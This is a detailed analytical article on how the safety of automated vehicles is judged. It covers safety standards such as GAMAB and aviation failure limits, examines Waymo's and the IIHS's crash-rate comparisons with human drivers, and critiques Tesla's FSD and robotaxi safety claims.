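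The cars must also have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a safety recall. Recalls usually deal with a specific fault, such as weak brakes, so a model with a high crash rate can stay on the road if nobody can find the reason. Koopman gives the example of a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old, which may have no fault that an engineer could isolate but could make a city's roads more dangerous if it replaced the existing traffic. A comparison with the average driver would reveal that problem, but not the one at the school crosswalk.

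Koopman adds conditions on traffic law, defensive driving, industry standards and the effect on the whole transport system. Several of these still compare the system with humans. For example, it has to drive as defensively as a competent commercial driver.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Engineering standards define safety without mentioning a human driver. ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in vehicle systems, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition includes no number and does not specify whose moral concepts count.

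A company has to spell out that judgment in its safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, considers a vehicle safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case. Koopman and Widen note that this gives whoever writes the safety case latitude to decide what "safe" means.

Waymo has published more about its process than most companies. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into those built into the car (a sensor blind spot), those in its driving (getting too close to other road users) and those in running the service (an intruder getting into a car). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies this analysis before major steps such as safety-relevant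 software updates, new areas and new vehicle types.

Most of Waymo's criteria involve no human baseline, including those for cybersecurity, blocking traffic, obeying road rules and handling rare situations that could cause severe injuries. Two criteria do use a human baseline, one comparing the predicted crash rate with a human rate and the other comparing the software's emergency responses with those of a model driver such as NIEON. Another criterion covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, so it could detect a shift of risk onto them.

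At Waymo, the person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which advises a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on mileage, a gradual rollout or fewer miles in a particular city. Waymo combines the twelve results by judgment, and Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked deployments. Koopman's approach is stricter, because a vehicle that fails any one condition is unacceptable.

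This process could catch many problems that a crash rate would miss, but outsiders can't tell how demanding it is. The 2025 paper includes no numerical targets, and Waymo's own staff set the targets, approve the releases and review the safety case.

### Limits from railways and aviation

Railways have a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the rule sets the safety level of the existing system as the minimum for a new one. In *Is it safe enough?*, a talk on European railway rules, van Veen (2014) noted its premise that the current situation is safe. That is reasonable for railways in western Europe, where serious accidents are rare, but much less so for roads. On roads, the existing system is human driving, so the rule becomes a comparison with the average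 driver.

Another railway rule, minimum endogenous mortality, doesn't compare a new system with the old one. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, which in rich countries is the rate for children aged about 5 to 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this at two deaths per 10,000 people a year. The usual limit for a new system is a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year, because people are exposed to many technical systems at once. About 12 people per 100,000 die on American roads each year, so human driving would exceed the limit about twelvefold.

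Aviation's best-known limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, planes historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of these came from failures of the plane's systems, or about one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the last step, which assumes that a large plane has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident and divides the allowance equally among them, giving each a limit of one per billion hours.

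The limit therefore comes from the accident record of planes that people flew and a round number for how many failures are possible. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, says that its values have not changed since the Concorde program and are not goals for the accident rate. Meeting the number isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA also restricts the numbers to hazards that engineers can control statistically, a description that fits a worn part better than software that misjudges a pedestrian.

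European railways use the same figure. Van Veen described a rule under which engineers need not further reduce the risk from a technical failure that could directly cause a catastrophe if that failure happens at most once per billion operating hours. A 2015 amendment kept that limit for accidents likely to kill many people and added a looser one, once per 10 million hours, for those likely to kill only a few.

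The aviation limit is less strict for cars than it sounds. If a car, like an aircraft, had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, it would have one every 10 million hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is one every 300 million miles, compared with one death every 83 million miles on American roads today. Across all American driving, that rate would still mean about 11,000 catastrophic failures a year. Showing that a car met the limit for even one of the 100 possible failures would also take an enormous amount of driving.

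### Fewer deaths, more pedestrians

Koopman and Widen quote an example from Goodall in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Suppose this happens every year in a country of 50 million people who drive 300 billion miles, or about 10 billion hours at 30 mph:

| Drivers | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
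| Machines | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |

Suppose also that the 100 additional pedestrian deaths have one cause, which is that the machines notice people too late on unlit roads. The rules then give different verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass | Total deaths fall by 36% |
| Overall at least as good (GAMAB) | Pass | The new system is safer as a whole |
| No group worse off | Fail | Pedestrian deaths rise by 20% |
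| No negligence | Unclear | It depends on whether a person driving that way would be negligent |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Probably fail | The deaths have an identifiable cause that engineers may be able to fix |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Fail | 3.2 deaths per 100,000 people, against a limit of 1 |
| Aviation limit | Fail | One death per 100 million hours from a single fault, ten times the limit |

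The mortality rule gives the strangest result, because it would keep the machines off the road and leave the driving to humans, who are more dangerous and kill 5 people per 100,000 in this country. If each pedestrian death counts as a catastrophe, whether the machines meet the aviation limit depends on how engineers divide up the faults. Ten separate faults that each killed ten pedestrians would all have met the limit, even though the same 100 people would have died.

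Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report, which recommended that no category of road user should face more risk even if total harm falls. How much an increase in one group's risk matters depends partly on whether the groups contain different people. In the example, someone who walks and rides as much as the average person sees their yearly risk of death fall from 5 to 3.2 per 100,000, even though their risk as a pedestrian rises, while someone who never gets into a car faces only the increase. In Koopman's harsher version, wealthy robotaxi riders face no risk and poorer pedestrians face three times as much as before, yet total American road deaths would still fall by more than 40%.

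The rule also requires someone to choose the groups. Koopman and Widen suggest about ten, including road workers, older people and people with darker skin. If a regulator ran an independent test for each of ten groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 40% chance of finding at least one group worse off when none was. Real groups overlap, so the figure is only a guide. With a small fleet, the regulator could instead miss a real difference. A fleet doing 1% of the driving in the example would kill about six pedestrians a year where humans would kill five, and nobody could distinguish that from chance.

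So far, Waymo's low count of crashes that injure cyclists doesn't suggest this kind of shift.

### What a strict rule can cost

Keeping the machines in the example off the road would save 100 pedestrians a year but lead to the deaths of 1,000 car occupants. Scientific American's *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"*, an opinion piece published a month after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, warned that blanket standards could reduce both the benefits of automated vehicles and their safety. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) identifies wording in German regulations that, read literally, would prohibit automated vehicles altogether, because no vehicle can operate without some risk.

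Koopman replies that his conditions are thresholds and don't require perfection. He accepts that meeting all of them may mean saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" at first, and expects companies to save more over time. But his reasons are mostly about what the public will accept. If people would tolerate the machines in the example, anyone opposed to them would need a separate argument that fairness to pedestrians justifies 900 more deaths a year.

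A regulator often has better options than refusing. It could allow the machines only on lit roads until engineers fixed the fault, which would keep many of the benefits without the additional pedestrian deaths. Waymo's release process includes limits like this on where and how much its cars drive. A strict rule does the most damage when it allows only approving or rejecting the whole system.

Absolute standards also tend to involve a comparison with human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, American regulators judge whether a risk is unreasonable partly by how useful the product is and how feasible it is to remove the risk. A robotaxi's usefulness depends on how people would travel without it. The 2025 review found that European Union and UN rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but still take human driving as the baseline.

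*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that ISO 21448, a standard for the driving behavior of automated vehicles, offers several ways to justify a risk, including GAMAB, minimum endogenous mortality and positive risk balance. All of them need a benchmark. It doesn't have to be a human driver, but human crash records are usually the most relevant data available. A company that claims its cars pose no unreasonable risk should therefore publish which human baselines it used and by how much its cars had to beat them.

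## Crash rates per mile: what the robotaxi records show

Waymo publishes a crash-rate comparison with one human baseline, the average driver. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo reports these rates per million miles:

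| Outcome | Waymo | Average human | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

The counts in the last two columns follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided. Three serious crashes is a small number, but the gap between 3 and 58 is too large for chance to explain. If the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

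Whether the human figure is right depends on a series of choices that Waymo makes before it divides anything by miles.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports that federal rules require from companies running automated vehicles. It drops crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which its car was in a parking space, because police records don't count such vehicles either. This applies the same rule to Waymo and human drivers, but if a Waymo swerved and made two other cars collide, the crash would not appear in Waymo's rate.

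Waymo also needs outcomes that company reports and police records count in the same way. Minor damage doesn't work well because companies report it and most people don't. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The headline figures therefore count crashes that caused injuries and crashes that set off airbags. An injury crash is one in which anyone involved was hurt, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

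In June 2025, regulators raised the damage threshold above which companies must report a crash, and Waymo (2025) describes adapting its data to the change. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so the change should have little effect on the headline rates.

The human baseline has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Counting crashes makes a robotaxi look almost twice as bad as it should, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier studies whose human baselines use the wrong unit.

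Waymo then adjusts the human rate for injury crashes that people never report. Using the federal estimate that 32% go unreported, it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the human rate would be 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be noticeably smaller, though still large, at 74%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily give a confidence interval for the estimate. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries. If people also leave some of those crashes unreported, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

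The human baseline has to exclude freeways because Waymo's figures cover only surface streets. Freeways have no intersections and few pedestrians, and in 2023 the national death rate per mile was 2.7 times higher on surface streets. Including freeway miles would make human drivers look safer than they are on surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so its record doesn't yet show how well its cars handle freeways. Any future freeway comparison will need local figures, since Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that human injury-crash rates on freeways ranged from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta.

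### Weighting the baseline to the streets driven

The last adjustment, for where within a county the cars drive, is the hardest to check. Waymo's earlier human baselines came from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) and used one crash rate for each county. But passengers choose where robotaxis go, and Waymo's miles are concentrated in commercial districts, where human drivers crash more often than on quiet residential streets.

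In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) divided each county into cells of about half a square mile and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by its share of Waymo's miles.

Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and split their driving evenly between the two. Their average is four crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the weighted human rate is five, which is what people would average if they split their driving the same way.

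In San Francisco the weighting raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47%, depending on the severity of the crashes. It raised the rate by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix, and in Los Angeles the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. Waymo's own employees made these large changes to the baseline their company is judged against, but the reasoning is sound, and since March 2025 Waymo (2025) has published the mileage data that outsiders need to repeat the calculation. The data on human traffic are weaker because the federal files have no road-by-road counts for many minor and local roads, so some cells probably have the wrong human crash rate.

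The weighting also ignores the time of day. People crash more often late at night, and a taxi service may do more of its driving then. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for time of day in San Francisco, the human crash rates changed by between −2% and +16%, so omitting this adjustment probably doesn't make Waymo look much safer than it is. Waymo's researchers have since built human baselines by hour and day of the week (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*).

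### The insurance institute's study

To account for crashes that people don't report, Waymo adds them to the human crash count. Teoh and the other IIHS researchers instead left the human records unchanged and removed the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported.

The three researchers began with 1,692 company filings from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 separate incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash, and two with incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three had to agree. They kept 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

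| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo's million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49. The interval for the reduction in nonfatal injuries alone is 68% to 89%. Teoh and colleagues left out of the injury count seven Waymo crashes that had injuries of unknown severity or no clear record of whether anyone was hurt. If all seven were injury crashes and none of the unclear human crashes were, the reduction would still be about 72%.

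The overall human rate of 4.06 is flawed because human miles and Waymo's miles are spread differently across the four cities. Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. People driving Waymo's miles in each city would have had about 192 police-reported crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so the difference in distribution hardly matters here.

Waymo had driven too few miles in Austin, only 555,000, to show whether the city is an exception. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance and Waymo had two, an excess of 3.6% before rounding. (IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%.) With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there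 than human drivers would have had.

The higher rate of crashes with cyclists, mentioned earlier, is just as inconclusive because it rests on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. Company reports are also more likely than police records to include very minor contact with a cyclist, and Waymo's later, larger count indicates a lower rate than human drivers'.

### How much depends on judgment

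The IIHS result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers excluded. Of the 372 reported crashes involving driverless Waymos, they were confident that a person would have reported 25. They marked another 39 as "maybe" and counted those too. If they had counted only the 25, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate.

The three researchers could also have rejected too many crashes. For Waymo's crash rate to match that of human drivers, 128 of the 308 rejected crashes, about two in five, would have to be reportable. Three careful readers seem unlikely to make that many mistakes. But the companies wrote the descriptions they read, and Jang found that such descriptions often leave out important facts. In Jang's study, a language model sorted crash descriptions using a similar rule. Of the crashes whose report form named a police agency, the model labelled 47% as not reportable,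 nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

Teoh and colleagues checked for this and found signs of police involvement in 16% of all the crashes they rejected. If the same share applied to the driverless Waymos, it would add about 49 crashes, and the reduction would shrink from 67% to 41%. This is probably too pessimistic, because police may take more interest in a crash involving a company's driverless car than in an ordinary minor crash, and an officer who attends doesn't always file a report. Still, the true margin of error is wider than the published confidence interval, which accounts only for chance.

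### Why San Francisco has two human baselines

Waymo says that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues report for San Francisco.

Some of it can be traced by undoing the adjustments one at a time:

| Version of the San Francisco baseline | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo, as published | 6.71 |
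| Waymo, without the correction for unreported crashes | 4.56 |
| Waymo, also without street weighting | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| IIHS, 2022 and 2023 only | 1.39 |
| IIHS, as published (2022 to 2024) | 1.27 |

The third row is a range because Chen and colleagues, using Waymo's driving up to mid-2024, found different effects at different crash severities. The period makes a small difference. In the federal data, human mileage around San Francisco rose 29% from 2023 to 2024 while crashes barely changed, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reported mileage.

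Most of the remaining two- to threefold gap is probably due to the difference in area. IIHS used the whole urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's baseline uses the counties where it operates, and during the IIHS study its cars stayed roughly within San Francisco, where the streets are denser. Different definitions account for some of the rest. IIHS included trucks and motorcycles, left out crashes of unknown severity, and had to sort some California roads into freeways and streets by name. The published figures aren't detailed enough to break the gap down further.

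A low human baseline doesn't automatically make Waymo look worse, because each study also counts Waymo's crashes differently. Teoh and colleagues left out minor injuries that a person might not have reported, so their San Francisco rate for Waymo is 0.31, 76% below the human rate of 1.27. Waymo includes those injuries, so its own figure for the city is 0.67, 90% below a human rate of 6.71. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the IIHS's 1.27 would show a reduction of only 47%, but it would compare nearly all the injuries in Waymo's crashes with only the police-reported injuries in human drivers' crashes.

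The 35% reduction for crashes of all kinds in San Francisco probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human data seem to omit many minor crashes. Chen and colleagues note that some Californian police agencies send the state only some of their records of damage-only crashes, or none. In the IIHS data, 53% of human crashes in San Francisco involved injuries, compared with 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes were missing.

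San Francisco matters a great deal to Waymo's overall result. It supplied 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. One way to test the 82% reduction is to take out the parts of the baseline that are most open to dispute:

| Human baseline for injury crashes | Human rate | Waymo rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
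| Without San Francisco | 2.49 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Without either | 1.69 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Without either, for an attentive driver | 1.13 | 0.67 | 40% |

The last row uses an estimate by Noah Goodall, who proposed the careful-driving baseline discussed earlier. As Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues describe it, sober, rested, attentive and cautious people crash at two-thirds of the average rate. That is a national figure for police-reportable crashes, so applying it to injuries in four cities is questionable. Dropping the correction for unreported crashes is also unfair to Waymo, which has to report its own. Removing the street weighting would narrow the gap further, though probably not close it. Even with several assumptions that count against it, Waymo does better than the attentive driver. A car only 20% or 30% safer than average could pass or fail depending on any one of these choices.

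### Empty cars

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Of the crashes involving empty Waymos, 25 (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes (55%) in which the Waymo had passengers.

Some driverless cars are empty when they crash, and Jang measured how much this affects crash severity. After excluding minor crashes, Jang found that 28% of 167 driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among the 80 crashes in which the driverless car had someone in it, the injury share was 44% and the gap fell to 21.8 points, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the original gap.

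Jang's 42% figure concerns how often a crash hurts someone once it has happened. It doesn't count the crashes that Waymo's cars avoid, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety record comes from empty cars. If every driverless car in Jang's sample had carried passengers and 44% of the crashes had injured someone, there would have been 56% more injury crashes. The same increase would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, which is 72% below the human rate instead of 82%. This is only a rough guide because, as Jang warns, trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

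Waymo's best response to doubts about its injury figures is its rate of crashes with a deployed airbag, which is also 82% below the human rate. A Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the comparison doesn't use the correction for unreported crashes. San Francisco is also less unusual by this measure, with a human rate 1.5 times that of Phoenix, compared with 3.4 times for injuries. Airbag deployments are probably a more reliable measure than injuries of how well the software drives.

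Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a city that wants fewer people hurt, an empty car that crashes without injuring anyone is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, although extra traffic from empty trips could reduce or reverse it. Someone who wants to know whether the machine drives better than a person should exclude that benefit.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

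Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the human figure of 169, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes.

In most of these crashes, another road user seems to hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes. Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that result just includes no difference. There is no sign that they are rear-ended more often than human drivers. Critics sometimes suspect that automated cars cause such crashes by braking abruptly. If Waymos did this often enough to outweigh their other advantages, they would be rear-ended more often than human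 drivers.

Jang's comparison of crash types also covers companies other than Waymo. In rear-end crashes serious enough to pass a severity test, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the ratio was 14 per 100, but with an interval from 0 to 45. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers.

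Some apparent differences came from the way companies keep records. When Jang counted any crash that ended with a tow as serious, backing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human-driven ones. But companies often tow an automated car because it can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes qualified as serious.

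The companies' descriptions also caused problems here. The report form separately records which parts of the vehicles made contact, and these data showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model, which read the companies' descriptions, classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of those, so Jang used the contact data for the rear-end result.

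### Whether we know yet

The transport writer David Zipper argued in 2026 that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. He is right about robotaxis as a class. In the IIHS study, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes and Waymo's had 64, but IIHS had no comparable mileage for Cruise, so we can't tell from the counts which drove more safely. Zoox and Waymo's other remaining competitors don't publish comparable mileage. Zipper is also right about deaths, which are so rare that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to settle the question.

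The view that robotaxis have not been shown to be safer than human drivers is much harder to defend for Waymo's injury record. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said in July that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also favor Waymo by a wide margin.

Waymo's tiny share of American driving, which Schwartz raised as an objection, is a weak reason to doubt its results. To test the effect of this imbalance, Waymo took an earlier comparison, based on its 34 airbag crashes in 71 million miles, and recalculated the result with human baselines of different sizes while keeping its own figures fixed. The reduction in airbag crashes was statistically significant even with only 10 million human miles, and the confidence interval hardly changed above 100 million.

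A better reason for caution is that so much of the evidence comes through Waymo. It supplies the mileage, writes the crash descriptions and designed the human baseline on its own page. The IIHS study also relied on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. IIHS and Waymo researchers wrote the field's guidelines for such studies together in *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). That is a sensible way to agree on methods, but it makes the two organizations less independent than they might appear. Waymo must by law report crashes, and it links each one it counts to a public federal record, but its mileage has no such check. For inflated mileage alone to explain the 82% reduction, though, Waymo would have to have driven only about 49 million of the 271 million miles it claims, which would be hard to hide in cities where anyone can count its cars.

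Past crash rates also don't guarantee future performance. Teoh and colleagues say their results may not apply to new cities, and Waymo pools data from many software versions, so a recent decline in safety could take a while to show. Results from the expansion so far are reassuring. About four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles came after the IIHS study ended, and in Atlanta, which wasn't in the study, Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

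Harkey also said the federal data aren't good enough to keep monitoring robotaxis as they spread. Three researchers spent a long time reading the descriptions of 736 crashes by hand, and they call the method unsustainable. They want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separate driverless from supervised miles, and grade injuries on the scale police use.

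## Miles, trips or situations: what to divide by

Even if every company reported its mileage, as the IIHS researchers want, how an AI system compares with human drivers may depend on whether we divide crashes by miles, trips or situations. Each rate measures something different.

| Divide by | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | How many crashes come with each mile of this traffic? | Treats a quiet freeway and a crowded street as equal |
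| Passenger miles | How many crashes come with moving people a given distance? | Depends on how full the cars are |
| Hours | How risky is an hour on the road? | Makes slow driving look safer |
| Trips | How risky is it to get somewhere this way? | Treats a short errand and a long journey as equal |
| Encounters with a hazard | How well does the driver handle this hazard? | Someone has to count the encounters that ended safely |

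The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends on what crashes are divided by. Abdelhalim's study of its California service covered 13.8 million trips, 19.3 million passengers and 86.3 million miles, according to a news report quoted under DSHR's blog post *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026). That is about 6.3 miles and 1.4 passengers per trip, so Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million vehicle miles would be about 4.2 per million trips. With 44% of miles driven empty, the rate would be about 0.86 per million passenger miles. Someone driving alone covers one passenger mile per vehicle mile, so the human rate stays at 3.77 and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 77%. Against a car with two people in it, the advantage would be about 55%.

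Dividing by hours instead of miles changes how roads compare. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways, where they average 60 mph, and four times per million miles on streets, where they average 20 mph. They then crash 60 times per million hours on freeways and 80 times on streets. Freeways have 75% fewer crashes than streets per mile, but only 25% fewer per hour.

### Worse on every road, better overall

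Those two crash rates can also produce a badly misleading comparison. Suppose people drive 30% of their miles on freeways, while a machine drives 90% of its miles there and crashes 20% more often than people do on each kind of road.

| | Freeway crashes per million miles | Street crashes per million miles | Share of miles on freeways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.10 |
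| Machine | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.56 |

The machine's overall rate is half the human rate, even though it drives worse everywhere. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. More data would not help, because both overall rates are correct.

Comparing both drivers on the same mix of roads fixes this. On the human mix, the machine would crash 3.72 times per million miles, against 3.10 for people. On the machine's mix, people would crash 1.30 times per million miles, against 1.56 for the machine. Either way, the machine crashes 20% more often. If its disadvantage differed between freeways and streets, the two comparisons would give different answers, and the right choice would depend on where the machine will be used. The human mix suits a machine that will take over all driving, and the machine's mix suits one that will stay on the roads it uses now. Waymo's street weighting uses the machine's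 mix.

### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route while the owner watches the road and remains responsible. According to Reuters (2026), Tesla's finance chief claimed in July 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla then dropped Autopilot, its simpler system for highways, from the calculation, and the claim fell to seven times. By November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla.

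The sevenfold claim rests on one major collision every 5.1 million miles with FSD and one every 699,000 miles for the average American vehicle, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). But Tesla counts different events for each figure. For FSD, it counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys. For human drivers, it counts vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and many of those crashes don't set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the original calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the claimed advantage fell from ten times to about three. The same correction would reduce seven times to a little over two.

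That still compares new cars with old ones. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), Koopman argued that FSD should be compared with Teslas driven by people to determine whether it improves safety.

Tesla has published the data for this in Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for approval in Europe. It covers North American driving from January to October 2025, when FSD on Tesla's newer hardware had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, or 0.20 per million. The reductions below follow from Tesla's counts, except that the first human rate is the American average above:

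| Human baseline | Major collisions per million miles | FSD's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Average American vehicle, by Tesla's estimate | 1.43 | 86% |
| Early Teslas without active safety features | 1.18 | 83% |
| Teslas with active safety features | 0.51 | 61% |
| The same Teslas, on FSD's mix of roads | 0.39 | 49% |

FSD drove 63% of its miles on highways, compared with 46% for people driving similar Teslas. On FSD's mix of roads, those people would have had about 752 major collisions, so road type explains some of the apparent benefit but not most of it. Unlike the invented machine, FSD also has a lower collision rate than those drivers on every type of road. Its rate is 45% lower on highways and 40% lower on the smallest local streets.

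It is much less clear whether FSD caused that difference, because owners choose when to turn it on. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If owners take over in heavy rain, the dangerous miles count as human driving. Crashes that happen soon after FSD is turned off can also count as human driving. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

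FSD's true count would have to be nearly double the reported one to erase the 49% reduction. The five-second rule alone probably couldn't do that, but easier miles might explain much of the gap. Koopman thinks a fair comparison could go either way. A better test would give FSD to a random half of willing owners and compare the two groups over all their miles, whether the system was on or off. Then nobody's choice of when to use it could affect the result.

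Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 one. If FSD's crash rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, this shift alone would have raised its overall crash rate by about 7%. More city driving could therefore explain at least some of the fall in miles per collision that the newsletter treats as a sign that FSD is getting less safe.

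All these figures describe a person and a machine working together. When an owner brakes in time to correct FSD's mistake, no crash is recorded, so the 49% doesn't measure how safe the software would be alone. Counting takeovers instead tends to exaggerate the danger, because drivers take over when they think something might go wrong, and many of those moments would have ended harmlessly. For example, a writer quoted under DSHR's post compared one critical takeover every 1,996 miles, from a crowdsourced log, with one human crash every 375,000 miles, and concluded that FSD crashes 187 times as often as people.

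### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with employees on board who could stop the car. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figure, the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so several writers concluded that the robotaxis crashed four times as often as people.

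This comparison is unfair to Tesla for much the same reason that Tesla's own comparison is unfair to human drivers. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 5 mph, whereas robotaxi companies have to report many slighter contacts. Tesla also estimated the number of minor collisions by human drivers from the national tow-away rate and the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own cars.

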